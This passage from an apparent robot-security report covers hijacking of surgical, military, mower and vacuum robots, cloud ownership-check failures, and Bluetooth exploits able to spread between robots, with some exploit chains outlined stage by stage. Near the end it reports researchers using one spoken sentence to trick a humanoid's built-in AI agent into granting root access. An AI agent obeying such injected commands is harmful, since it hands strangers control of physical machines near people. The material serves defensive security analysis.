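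Their defence was a mathematical model of the arm that predicts what each torque command will do before the motors receive it. A prediction takes about 0.01 milliseconds. The detector raises an alarm if motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed all exceed their normal limits. The aim is to catch any jump of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a standard based on advice from surgeons. The team compared it with Raven II's existing safety checks in 3,286 simulated attacks:

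| What the attacker altered | Detector | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's input | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Operator's input | Model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Motor torque | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |
| Motor torque | Model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |

The model's average accuracy of 90%, the figure people usually quote, is only slightly higher than the existing checks' average of almost 88%. Its main advantage is that it catches many more of the dangerous cases, and does so before the arm moves. It also raises a false alarm in about 12% of harmless cases, and each one could halt an operation. The detector predicts sudden movements, so it would react the same way to an accidental fault as to an attack, although Sabouri describes it as distinguishing malicious orders from valid ones.

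Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, pointed out that the 2016 detector examines only commands, so it misses false data on the return path, such as an altered joint-position reading. They added simulated attacks to recordings from a real Raven II and measured the smallest deviation a monitor could detect. The monitor detected sudden jumps well below 1 millimetre, but could miss a deviation of the same size if the attacker introduced it gradually.

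A more sensitive alarm would not solve this, because it could mistake ordinary drift for an attack. During six hours under load with no attack, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position. Zhang and colleagues' monitor also makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision would produce about 160 false alarms an hour. The researchers propose adding a slower check that compares the joint's reported position with an independent sensor's reading over several hours.

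*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) demonstrates an attack that combines false commands with false feedback. While a robot was picking up and placing objects, the attack made it carry out unauthorised actions, and the operator's display continued to show the normal task. This worked in all 100 attempts without ROS 2's security features and in all 100 with them, because the attack changed messages before those features acted. Each check on whether the reported motion was physically plausible missed between 87% and 100% of attempts.

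An investigator may not recognise such an attack afterwards. In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) built malware for Raven II that tracked the robot's arms and acted at a critical stage of a hypothetical operation. They warn that if the result looks like an accidental failure, the people running the robot will probably treat it as one.

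### The same weaknesses in the Vision 60

Raven II is a laboratory machine, but researchers have also found vulnerabilities that allow all three grades of interference in the Vision 60, a military robot dog made by the US company Ghost Robotics.

Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published the first set of flaws in October 2025. The most serious, according to its *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), was that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet and take full control from another device. The robot accepts connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile network, so the attacker might not need to be nearby. The other two flaws were unprotected sockets on the robot's body and login details stored in its control app.

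A second advisory with the same title followed in July 2026. It covers a later version of the app and describes three more flaws in INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026):

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop.
- Someone with a modified app could join a live session, see the video and issue some commands. The real operator would stay connected and notice nothing.
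- An attacker on the local network could intercept and change messages, disconnect the operator's controller and prevent the operator from regaining control.

The last flaw allows the whole range of attacks, from blocking selected messages to altering them or taking over completely. The session-sharing flaw has no counterpart in the Raven II experiments. The surgeon in those experiments lost control at once and could tell something was wrong, whereas an operator who still has working video and a robot that responds to most commands may blame a bad connection.

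The advisories describe what an attacker could do, with no trials or success rates, and INCIBE lists no known attacks that use these flaws.

Sources disagree about whether a fix exists. vuln.today's *Vision 60*, a page on a site that collects security notices, labels all three July flaws "PATCH" and states that a vendor patch is available for the session-sharing one. This seems to be a misreading of the official CVE record for that flaw, in which INCIBE tagged a link "patch". The link leads to INCIBE's own advisory, and the record states that "No solution has been reported at this time." INCIBE's record for the lock-out flaw has the same tag and statement. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. was still reporting that there was no fix.

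There is no public evidence of a fix for the July flaws. Ghost Robotics may have sent one privately to military customers, who have reasons not to discuss it. It's unclear whether the October 2025 flaws remain, because the advisory on them gives the robot's version number, while the later advisory gives the app's.

### Checking who sent a command, and when

The Vision 60 is vulnerable because it doesn't use well-known protections. The first is mutual authentication, in which the controller and the robot each prove their identity to the other. If only the robot checks, an attacker can pose as the robot and send the operator false video. Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot has mutual authentication based on digital certificates, while the Vision 60's protocol has none.

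After this exchange, both sides share a secret key $k$. The controller uses it to calculate a short code for every message:

$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, t, m)$$

Here $m$ is the command, $n$ is a counter, $t$ is the time of sending and MAC stands for message authentication code. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid code for a new command or an altered one.

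The counter and the time let the robot check that a message is fresh. Suppose an attacker records an authentic command to walk forward and sends it again a minute later. Its code is still correct, but the robot rejects the copy because it has already accepted that value of $n$. Raven II also had a counter but didn't authenticate it, so an outsider could take control from the surgeon by sending a higher number.

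A counter doesn't catch a message that an attacker holds back and then delivers for the first time. To catch it, the robot has to compare $t$ with its own clock and discard commands that are too old. Bonaci and colleagues also recommend limiting how many commands the robot carries out per second. Otherwise, an attacker could hold back a batch of commands and release them in a burst, making the arms move fast and jerkily.

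The robot should also accept only one controller at a time, as Spot does with its lease. A lease would block the shared session on the Vision 60, provided the robot checks who holds it each time it receives a command. But if anyone can acquire the lease, an intruder who gets it first locks out the operator, so the operator needs an authenticated way to take it back.

These protections cover the link between one controller and one robot. If commands pass through the maker's cloud service, the maker's servers must also check who owns which robot.

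### Watchdogs and the jamming dilemma

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives and stops the robot if it runs out. Without one, a robot that loses its link while walking forward may keep walking.

How far it travels first depends on its speed $v$, the time $T$ before it reacts and its braking rate $a$:

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If an attacker delays commands by 200 ms, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels an extra 0.3 metres before it responds to an order to stop. If the link fails completely and the watchdog is set to 500 ms, the robot travels 0.75 metres before the watchdog acts. Braking at an assumed 3 metres per second squared adds another 0.38 metres in both cases, so a robot that loses its link stops after about 1.1 metres, which is far enough to hit someone standing a step away.

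The 500 ms watchdog would not react to the 200 ms delay, because messages that all arrive 200 ms late are still as close together as before and keep restarting the timer. It would probably not react to the loss of 90% of messages either. Students found Raven II almost unusable at that loss rate, but about 100 messages a second still got through, one every 10 ms on average. A watchdog therefore has to be combined with a limit on the age of commands. It must also ignore messages that fail authentication, or a hijacker could keep restarting the timer by sending commands.

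Raven II has its own watchdog, which serves a different purpose. The robot's control software sends a regular signal to a separate safety controller. If the software detects an unsafe motor command, it stops sending the signal, and the safety controller stops the robot. This guards against faults the software can recognise, but in the 2016 attack the malicious code changed the commands after the software had approved them.

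A shorter timer reduces the distance the robot travels before braking, to 0.15 metres at 100 ms in this example. But brief interruptions are common on Wi-Fi, and each one longer than the limit would stop the robot. Operators who have to restart a robot many times a day have good reason to lengthen the timer or turn it off.

A watchdog that stops the robot when messages stop arriving gives a jammer a reliable way to stop it. The jammer needs no key and no knowledge of the message format, only enough radio noise in the right place. Authentication doesn't prevent this attack, because the robot is reacting to the absence of messages. Without a watchdog, though, jamming can leave a moving robot with nobody in control.

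Which is worse depends on what the robot is doing. A robot dog can stand on level ground without the operator's help, so one that inspects a factory can usually stand still until the link returns. Sabouri argues that legged robots can't copy drones, which hover and wait when they lose contact, because legged robots have to keep balancing. This overstates the difference on level ground but is a better argument on stairs. The need to balance is also a good reason for "stop" to mean coming to a stand instead of cutting motor power.

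Designers can make jamming less effective by adding a second radio link on another band, or by having the robot slow down as the connection gets worse, so that it is already moving slowly if the link fails. They can also program it to walk back to where it last had a good signal, but then it has to navigate without supervision, and anyone who knows this can use a jammer to send it away. Sending away a robot that patrols a fence would help an intruder get past it just as well as stopping it.

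## Taking over many robots through the maker's remote access

The attacks on Raven II and the Vision 60 targeted the link between one robot and its operator. For many home robots, that link runs through the maker's servers, which also connect to every other robot of the same kind. In May 2026, Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, used such a system to drive a robot mower onto a reporter in the United States, and he could have picked any of thousands of mowers.

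### How a cloud service relays commands

A phone on the mobile network usually can't contact a robot at home directly, because the home's router blocks connections that start from outside. The robot therefore connects to the maker's server and keeps the connection open. When the owner presses a button in the app, the phone sends the server a command labelled with the robot's identity, and the server forwards it to the robot over that connection. The robot sends status reports and camera pictures back through the server to the phone.

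The server often runs a message broker. Like middleware, the broker sorts messages by topic, but it may connect a whole fleet. Each robot has its own topic for commands and another for status reports.

Before forwarding a command, the server should check who sent it (authentication) and whether that person may control that robot (authorisation). For authentication, it can use a password or a token that it issued when the owner logged in. For authorisation, it needs a record of who owns which robot. The maker can create this record during set-up, when the owner's phone is next to the robot, but has to update it whenever someone sells a robot or shares it with family.

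The server should forward a command from user $u$ to robot $r$ only if

$$u \text{ is authenticated} \quad\text{and}\quad (u, r) \in O$$

where $O$ is the record of permitted pairs. A server that skips the ownership check still turns away people without a login, and it works normally for honest customers because their apps only ask for their own robots. To discover the omission, a tester has to log in as one customer and try to reach another customer's robot.

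Encrypting the connections doesn't help. The attacker's command reaches the server over a properly encrypted connection, and the server passes it on over another.

### How one missing check exposes a fleet

Suppose a maker has sold 11,000 robots, each to a different owner, and one owner in a thousand has a password stolen. Someone who collects all the stolen passwords can access 11 robots if the maker checks that each robot belongs to the account holder, but can access all 11,000 with any one of those passwords if it doesn't. In that case, the attacker may not need to steal a password, since anyone who buys a robot gets a valid login.

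A hijacked radio link usually exposes one robot, because the attacker has to be within range and imitate one particular controller. If every unit of a model has the same weakness, the attacker can repeat the attack, but has to get near each robot. An attacker who works through a cloud service doesn't have to be nearby, and the service's status messages may also include each robot's location.

A central server makes security flaws easier to fix, because the maker can add an ownership check there and protect every robot at once, without waiting for owners to install an update.

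### Two ways into every Yarbo mower

Yarbo makes a yard robot that drives on tank treads and takes attachments for mowing, clearing snow or blowing leaves. It costs about $5,000 and weighs 200 pounds (about 90 kg) or slightly more. According to *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026), a report for the technology news site The Verge, Yarbo gives New York as its headquarters but is another name for Hanyang Tech, a company in Shenzhen.

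An outsider could command Yarbo's robots through the company's message broker. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists two separate flaws and credits Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec with finding both. Every copy of the phone app contained the same login for the broker, and the broker did not check whether a logged-in user owned the robot they were commanding. CISA warns that removing the shared login would not be enough, because any other compromised login would still give access to the whole fleet.

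The robots also had a maintenance tunnel, a permanent connection to Yarbo's servers through which support staff could log in to a robot's computer. It gave root access, and the root password was the same on every robot. If an owner changed the password, the next firmware update restored the old one. Owners could not turn off the tunnel, and a factory reset did not remove it, according to *CVE-2026-7413 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

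The severity scores for these flaws are misleading when read one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, CISA gives the shared login 9.8 and the missing ownership check 8.1. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), an advisory from AHA!, a hacker group that helped Makris disclose his findings, scores the tunnel at only 7.2, although the tunnel gives the attacker the most control. The formula lowers the score because the attacker needs a privileged login first, but one password provided that login on every Yarbo robot. AHA! acknowledges this in the advisory's text, concluding that the flaws together allow control of the whole fleet.

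### What Makris did from Germany

On a video call, Makris showed Hollister a map of Yarbo robots and took over one that was mowing a field in upstate New York. He steered it with an on-screen joystick while its camera showed a house in the background. He could also get owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and the coordinates of their homes. He had found 12 robots within 3 kilometres of a major power plant.

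Hollister checked some of this in person. He drove to an address in the hills of Silicon Valley and saw a Yarbo where Makris had said it would be. Its owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his. A second owner, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, also confirmed his own passwords and let Hollister and Makris use his robot for a test. Petach joined by video from elsewhere in California, so Hollister was the only one of the three at the house.

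Makris took control of Petach's robot both while it was idle and while it was mowing. Hollister then lay down in its path to see whether it would stop for a person. The blades were not spinning, and Makris drove the robot in reverse so that the treads would reach Hollister before the blades. The robot did not stop. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him with part of its weight until Makris drove it off him.

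The two were nearly 6,000 miles apart. Even through a straight optical fibre, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cover that distance, so Makris saw the contact late and his command to reverse arrived later still. Video processing and his own reaction time would have added to the delay. Because of such delays, a remote attacker can hurt someone without meaning to.

The test showed that a stranger on another continent could drive a heavy machine onto someone. Root access makes it plausible that the stranger could also start the blades with a person underneath, but the test did not show this. *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, concludes that the robot has no built-in protection against hitting obstacles. One test in reverse, under manual control, can't establish that, because the robot might behave differently when it drives forward or mows by itself.

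The evidence about the emergency stop is weaker, because Hollister reports only Makris's statement and does not describe a demonstration. Makris says that after someone presses the red button on the robot, an attacker can send a command that releases it. If so, the mower could restart while a bystander who had stopped it was clearing the blades.

### About 6,000 robots or about 11,000

Published counts of the exposed robots differ by almost a factor of two. Hollister reports that Makris's map showed about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe and that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. Kaspersky writes that Makris was tracking 6,000 when he published his findings, and Fox News also gives roughly 6,000.

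The regional map explains the 5,400 figure but not the 6,000. Makris had been studying the system since March, so the 6,000 may be an earlier count, or a count of the robots online at one time. Both explanations fit a total of 11,000, but neither source confirms either one. The security company ZeroPath (2026) notes that Yarbo reports more than 10,000 users, which makes 11,000 the better estimate of the whole fleet.

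Both figures are counts of robots within reach. Hollister describes Makris driving two of them.

### Yarbo's response

According to AHA!, Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026. He found no security contact, and customer support described the remote access as a safe feature. Yarbo told him that his robot remained "completely secure and under your exclusive control". He published his findings on 7 May, 25 days after first contacting the company, without waiting for a fix.

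Security researchers usually avoid this, because attackers can read the findings too. Makris argued that the access was deliberate and that Yarbo would not change it without public pressure. Yarbo's response supports him to some extent. One day later, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted the core findings in a company statement, apologised and reported that the company had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords (Yarbo, 2026).

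Yarbo (2026) reported more fixes in two undated updates. In the first, it said it had revoked the tunnel's shared credentials and removed the fixed login from the app. In the second, it said it had given each robot its own credentials and added the missing ownership check, so that a robot can exchange commands only with users who own it or have permission to use it.

The second update applies to robot firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6. In June, CISA had passed on Yarbo's advice to install app version 3.17.4 or later, so owners who installed only 3.17.4 may still lack some of the later protection. On 2 July, Kaspersky wrote that it was unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

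CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the two broker flaws, but this is only mildly reassuring. Yarbo promised, as one of its repairs, to start recording who used remote access, when and why, which suggests that it had no complete record before. Owners might not have noticed an intruder who only watched through the cameras.

### Vacuum cleaners, a robot dog and a case of real misuse

Three months before the Yarbo report, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. The servers accepted this token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

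This is the clearest example of a missing ownership check, because Azdoufal used his own valid login. The flaw exposed live video, microphone sound and maps of people's homes. Tatar (2026) reports in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that DJI sent out automatic patches. Azdoufal had not been looking for a flaw, but a hobby project and an AI assistant to do the analysis were enough to find one.

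Shark vacuums had a similar problem on a much larger scale. *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a cloud flaw that affected millions of devices and could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Modern Robotics & A.I. adds that the vacuums could command each other. Ownership checks therefore have to cover robots as well as people, because robots also log in to the cloud and someone who takes one apart may be able to use its credentials. The flaw was still unpatched on 20 July 2026, and Shark appears to have fixed it later that month.

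On the Go1, an older robot dog from Unitree, the weakness was in a remote-access service called CloudSail. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online, without logging in. An attacker could also take full control of a robot if its owner had never changed the default password. Because the interface didn't authenticate users, it couldn't have checked whether they owned the robot. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-2894, advises owners to disable the service on the robot.

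Makris also found the Go1 flaw, working with Kevin Finisterre. US officials had long worried that Chinese-made devices could allow foreign surveillance, and a US import restriction now cites such cases. Unitree's G1 humanoid has a separate cloud flaw involving a key.

In these cases, the people known to have gained access were researchers or, with DJI, a curious customer. In May 2024, however, strangers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in US homes, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October. They drove the vacuums around and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. In Los Angeles, one vacuum chased a family's dog.

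Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. If that is right, an ownership check would not have stopped the attackers, because they logged in with the owners' passwords. Credential stuffing would also explain why there were only a few victims, since each stolen password opened one account. The video feed also had a PIN, but researchers had shown months earlier that only the phone app checked it. An attacker with modified software could skip that step, so the server or the robot should have checked the PIN.

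Reporters also tested a Bluetooth attack on the same model. In *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*, they use a researcher's software to access the camera and microphone of a volunteer's vacuum. The attack requires someone to be near the robot and doesn't depend on the owner's password.

| Robot | What an outsider could reach | What someone did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo mower | Driving, cameras, locations and root access on about 11,000 robots | Makris drove two and retrieved owners' data | Separate credentials and an ownership check |
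| DJI Romo | Video, sound and home maps from nearly 7,000 vacuums | Azdoufal made thousands identify themselves and accept commands | Automatic patches |
| Shark vacuums | Cameras, maps and Wi-Fi passwords on millions of devices | Unclear | Apparently patched in late July 2026 |
| Unitree Go1 | Location and video; full control with a default password | Unclear | Advice to disable the service |
| Ecovacs X2 | Camera, speaker and driving, one account at a time | Strangers harassed people in their homes | Password changes and a promised update |

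The worst known misuse relied on leaked passwords, one of the least powerful methods in the table. Leaked passwords are easy to get, and someone who wants to frighten a family needs only one robot. The fleet-wide flaws could have caused far more harm, but fewer people knew about them, and most of the people known to have found them reported them.

*Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another mower maker. Some allowed remote control of a mower, and an attacker could have collected about 337,000 accounts.

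### Whether a deliberate maintenance channel is a vulnerability

Yarbo's shared password was plainly a mistake, but the company built the remote-access tunnel on purpose. A vulnerability usually means a weakness that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. Because the tunnel did what its designers intended, it can count as a vulnerability only if those rules include the owner's wishes as well as the maker's.

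Yarbo told Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, that without remote diagnosis it would take longer to resolve safety, connectivity and service problems, especially where nobody could easily inspect the robot. This is a fair point for a 90 kg machine that may be hundreds of miles from the nearest technician. Kohlmann also defended the software that restored deleted files, including parts of the tunnel, as protection against accidental damage. He acknowledged that it could undermine trust when it made remote access hard to remove.

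In its first statement, Yarbo proposed to keep the tunnel but restrict it to authorised staff who had the user's permission. In *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, Hollister (2026) replied that the company had already claimed, falsely, that only authorised staff could get in. He asked why customers couldn't decide whether their robots had a tunnel. AHA! takes a similar view. It gave the tunnel and the shared password separate CVE numbers, and asked Yarbo to remove the tunnel.

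A hidden tunnel that the owner can't turn off is a vulnerability however good its password is. If Yarbo had only given every robot its own strong password, an outsider could no longer have logged in to all of them with one password, but a dishonest employee or an intruder in Yarbo's support system could still have driven a stranger's mower. The owner would not have known that the tunnel existed and could not have closed it. A teleoperation hijack is defined by who is authorised to control the robot, so even a well-meaning technician would have been an intruder.

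Removing the support tunnel reduces the number of people who can misuse the maker's power over its robots. The best argument against removing it is that the maker can still run any code it likes by sending a firmware update, but updates are easier to control. A maker can require several people to approve an update, and researchers can examine the files afterwards. A tunnel lets one person act on one robot immediately and may leave no trace.

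Two days after defending permanent access, Yarbo reversed its position, and Kohlmann told Hollister that there should be no remote access unless the user opts in. A small set-up program would stay inactive on the robot until the owner started it, then install a temporary tunnel for one use. Owners could first send support a log file, which may be enough to diagnose the fault. Neither of Yarbo's later updates describes this opt-in system as finished.

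A design like this could meet both sides' concerns under three conditions:

- The owner consents to each session, and the robot itself enforces this. If the maker's server enforced it, an intruder there could skip the request.
- The tunnel closes after a fixed time, even if the technician forgets to end the session. A fault that takes longer requires new consent.
- The owner can see who connected, when and for what reason. Someone with root access could erase a log on the robot, so a copy has to exist elsewhere.

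The maker could still diagnose a robot without sending a technician, but it couldn't help when the owner can't be reached. This matters most if a robot is behaving dangerously. In that case, the maker needs only a way to stop the robot, which is much less than root access.

Checking that a maker keeps such a promise is harder. Yarbo is giving each robot a unique root password that it will not share with customers. This keeps attackers out, but it also stops owners from checking whether the tunnel is gone. Kohlmann suggested that Makris might be able to confirm the changes.

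## Firmware exploits that spread from robot to robot

Each robot that a worm infects attacks the next one, so the worm doesn't depend on a central server, unlike an attack through a maker's cloud service. It can keep spreading after the attacker has left, and it may reach robots that have no internet connection.

### What a worm needs

A worm can spread among robots only under three conditions:

- The robots have a flaw that lets code in without any action by a user. If owners had to approve a file, the worm would stop at the first owner who refused.
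- An infected robot has a carrier, meaning a connection over which it can attack the next robot. Bluetooth is an obvious one, because many robots use it for Wi-Fi set-up. A local network or the maker's cloud could also serve.
- Enough vulnerable robots are within reach of each other.

Engineers who call a flaw wormable usually mean that it meets the first two conditions. An actual worm also has to find its next target, run the attack unattended and install a copy that does the same. The only good evidence that a worm works is a test on real devices, but a successful test does not show that the worm has spread to devices whose owners took no part in it.

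Writers often fail to distinguish these claims. In a survey, for example, Sabouri writes that researchers have "demonstrated wormable exploits capable of propagating across robot fleets". Sabouri is referring to UniPwn, a 2025 disclosure whose published code only restarted a robot.

The best-known precedent is an attack on Philips Hue smart lamps, which Ronen and colleagues described in *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017). The lamps communicate over a short-range radio standard called ZigBee. The malware moved directly from one lamp to its neighbor, according to *A Survey of Machine and Deep Learning Methods for Internet of Things* (2018). All the lamps used the same key to check new firmware. The researchers recovered this key with cheap equipment and could then produce firmware that any of the lamps would accept as the maker's own.

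### UniPwn

In May 2025, Makris, Finisterre and a third researcher, Konstantin Severov, told Unitree that anyone within Bluetooth range could get root access to its robots. They published the flaw as UniPwn on 20 September. It affects the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls UniPwn the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid known to the magazine.

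The attack goes through this set-up connection and combines three weaknesses:

- A shared key. The robot accepted only encrypted set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, which Makris had made public in July.
- Weak authentication. To decide whether a user was genuine, the robot checked only for a fixed word encrypted with that key. Anyone who had the key could therefore log in to any of the robots.
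- Unchecked text. The robot put the Wi-Fi name and password into an operating-system command, which it ran as root. This allowed a command injection, as in the Universal Robots flaw.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) covers the third weakness and gives it a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. As with Yarbo's tunnel, the score assumes the attacker already has a login, which was easy to get. AHA! notes that a proper login would block the attack, but any legitimate user could still become root, which is a smaller problem.

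AHA! reports that the flaw affects every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with the firmware current at the time, but the tested versions it lists are all for the Go2 and G1. The wider claim is plausible because Unitree's models use firmware from a single codebase, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains. Shared code also helps a worm spread between models. A robot dog could infect a humanoid, for example, which puts more vulnerable robots within reach.

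The argument that UniPwn is wormable is that an infected robot can use its Bluetooth radio to look for other Unitree robots and repeat the attack. However, CISA rated the flaw as not automatable, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The two judgements may be about different attackers. A person has to come within range of the first robot, which is hard to automate, but an infected robot in a laboratory may already be beside several others. The disclosure doesn't report a test in which the code passes from one robot to another, which would be stronger evidence than either judgement.

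Unlike a lamp, a robot can also carry the attack to its targets. AHA! describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over one robot at a bomb disposal or a hostage situation and walks it towards others, infecting them as they come into range.

On 20 July 2025, Unitree told the researchers that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying to them that month. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! reported on 7 October that recent updates still did not remove the flaw.

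Until a fix arrived, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. This was harder than it sounds. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum.

### UniBLEed

Laflamme, who had found the Go2 flaws in 2025, then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid for education and research. On 27 August 2026, he published two ways to gain root access under the name UniBLEed.

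The first, CVE-2026-76639, requires a connection to the robot's network. The robot's chatbot didn't properly check the file names of uploaded documents, so an attacker could make it save a file in another program's folder (path traversal). That program would then run the file as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two more weaknesses on the same route: a gateway that passed outside messages into the robot's DDS network without authentication, and a key stored where any program on the robot could read it.

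The second route, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and has four stages:

1. An attacker's device asks the robot for its key. The robot gives the key to any device nearby, but in an encrypted package that only Unitree's servers can open.
2. The attacker sends the package to Unitree's cloud service. The service opened it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that account owned the robot.
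3. With the key, the attacker logs in to the robot over Bluetooth and can change its Wi-Fi settings.
4. The attacker sends the Bluetooth program more text than it has reserved memory for. The program doesn't check the length, so the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that runs the attacker's code as root. This is a buffer overflow.

The routes rely on separate flaws, but Laflamme used the first route to locate the Bluetooth program in memory, which made the last stage of the second route reliable.

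Each G1 EDU had its own key, unlike the robots in UniPwn, which shared one. AHA! tested UniPwn on G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4, and Laflamme's range of affected versions starts at 1.4.5, so Unitree may have changed the Bluetooth login between those versions. But separate keys were little better than a shared one as long as the cloud service would open any robot's package for any customer.

The attack required a Unitree login for the cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as possible without pairing or credentials, but this is true only of the Bluetooth connection. Because of the login requirement, an infected robot could spread a worm only if it had internet access and a working account, or a store of keys collected in advance.

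Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread. One compromised G1 automatically attacked a second over Bluetooth, with both robots in the same room. This is better evidence than exists for UniPwn, because the code passed from one robot to another. But the test covered only one step, and a test with three robots could have shown whether the second would infect a third.

Unitree handled this report much better than the one on UniPwn. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), it added the ownership check to its cloud service and paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty between 1 July and 6 August 2026. The check blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, because an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or the robot's key from an earlier request.

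Anyone who collected keys before July can still use them unless Unitree has replaced them. And if a company links all its robots to one account, a thief with that account's password can presumably get the keys to the whole fleet, and a worm would need only those keys to spread inside one warehouse.

The flaws on the robot itself are harder to fix. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots running firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to the Russian technology magazine Xakep. Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not announced which public versions include the patches, and The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version. No one has confirmed that the flaws affect other Unitree models, but those models are worth checking because the company tends to share code between them.

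### The demonstration in Shanghai

In 2025, researchers from the security company DARKNAVY attacked humanoid robots at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. They took over one robot by speaking to it. That robot then used short-range radio to take over a second robot, which had no network connection. The second takeover took minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

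If this is accurate, it is the clearest public demonstration of an attack spreading to an offline robot. But the accounts of the second robot are second-hand. The Slashdot item quotes a report that credits the business news service Yicai Global, and OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also summarizes someone else's report.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Shipei Qu of DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute while a Yicai Global reporter watched. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The article doesn't mention the attack spreading to a second robot.

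DARKNAVY's researchers have confirmed the voice attack themselves. Qu, Xu and Xiao, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker congress in Hamburg that December, explained that one spoken or written sentence could trick the robot's built-in AI agent into giving them root access. Their summary of the talk also covers hijacking over Bluetooth, but no step from robot to robot. heise's *39C3*, a report on the talk, describes a botnet of thousands of robots as a theoretical possibility. (A botnet is a group of infected devices that an attacker controls together.)

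The demonstration therefore probably happened in some form, but it's unclear how automatic it was. A researcher who uses one robot's radio to attack another has shown that a robot can carry the attack, but a worm would have to spread without a person triggering each attack.

| Case | What passed between devices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Philips Hue lamps | Malware, from one lamp to the next | Survey's account of Ronen and colleagues |
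| UniPwn | Nothing; the published code restarted a robot | IEEE Spectrum |
| UniBLEed | An automatic attack, between two G1s in one room | Laflamme's test, as The Hacker News and Xakep report it |
| DARKNAVY in Shanghai | Control of an offline robot | Second-hand reports |

None of these disclosures and news reports describes a worm spreading among customers' robots. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) reports that UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is only weak evidence that no such infections have occurred, because few owners would know how to look for one.

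### How many robots are enough

Suppose a worm on an infected robot always infects every vulnerable robot within radio range $r$. The worm then spreads from robot to robot until it has taken over the whole cluster. The size of an outbreak depends on whether the robots form many small clusters or a single large one.

Ronen and colleagues answered this for lamps with percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into a connected whole. It assumes the devices stand still at random positions in an area $A$. If each device is at the centre of a disc of radius $r/2$, two discs overlap exactly when their devices are within $r$ of each other, so a worm can travel along any chain of overlapping discs.

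When there are few discs, the chains are short. As their number grows, the clusters merge, and at a critical density one giant cluster appears that contains a sizeable share of all the devices. Nobody has found the exact threshold, but numerical estimates put it where the number of discs per unit area, multiplied by the area of one disc, is about 1.128, according to *Topological data analysis of continuum percolation with disks* (2018). For $N$ devices this gives

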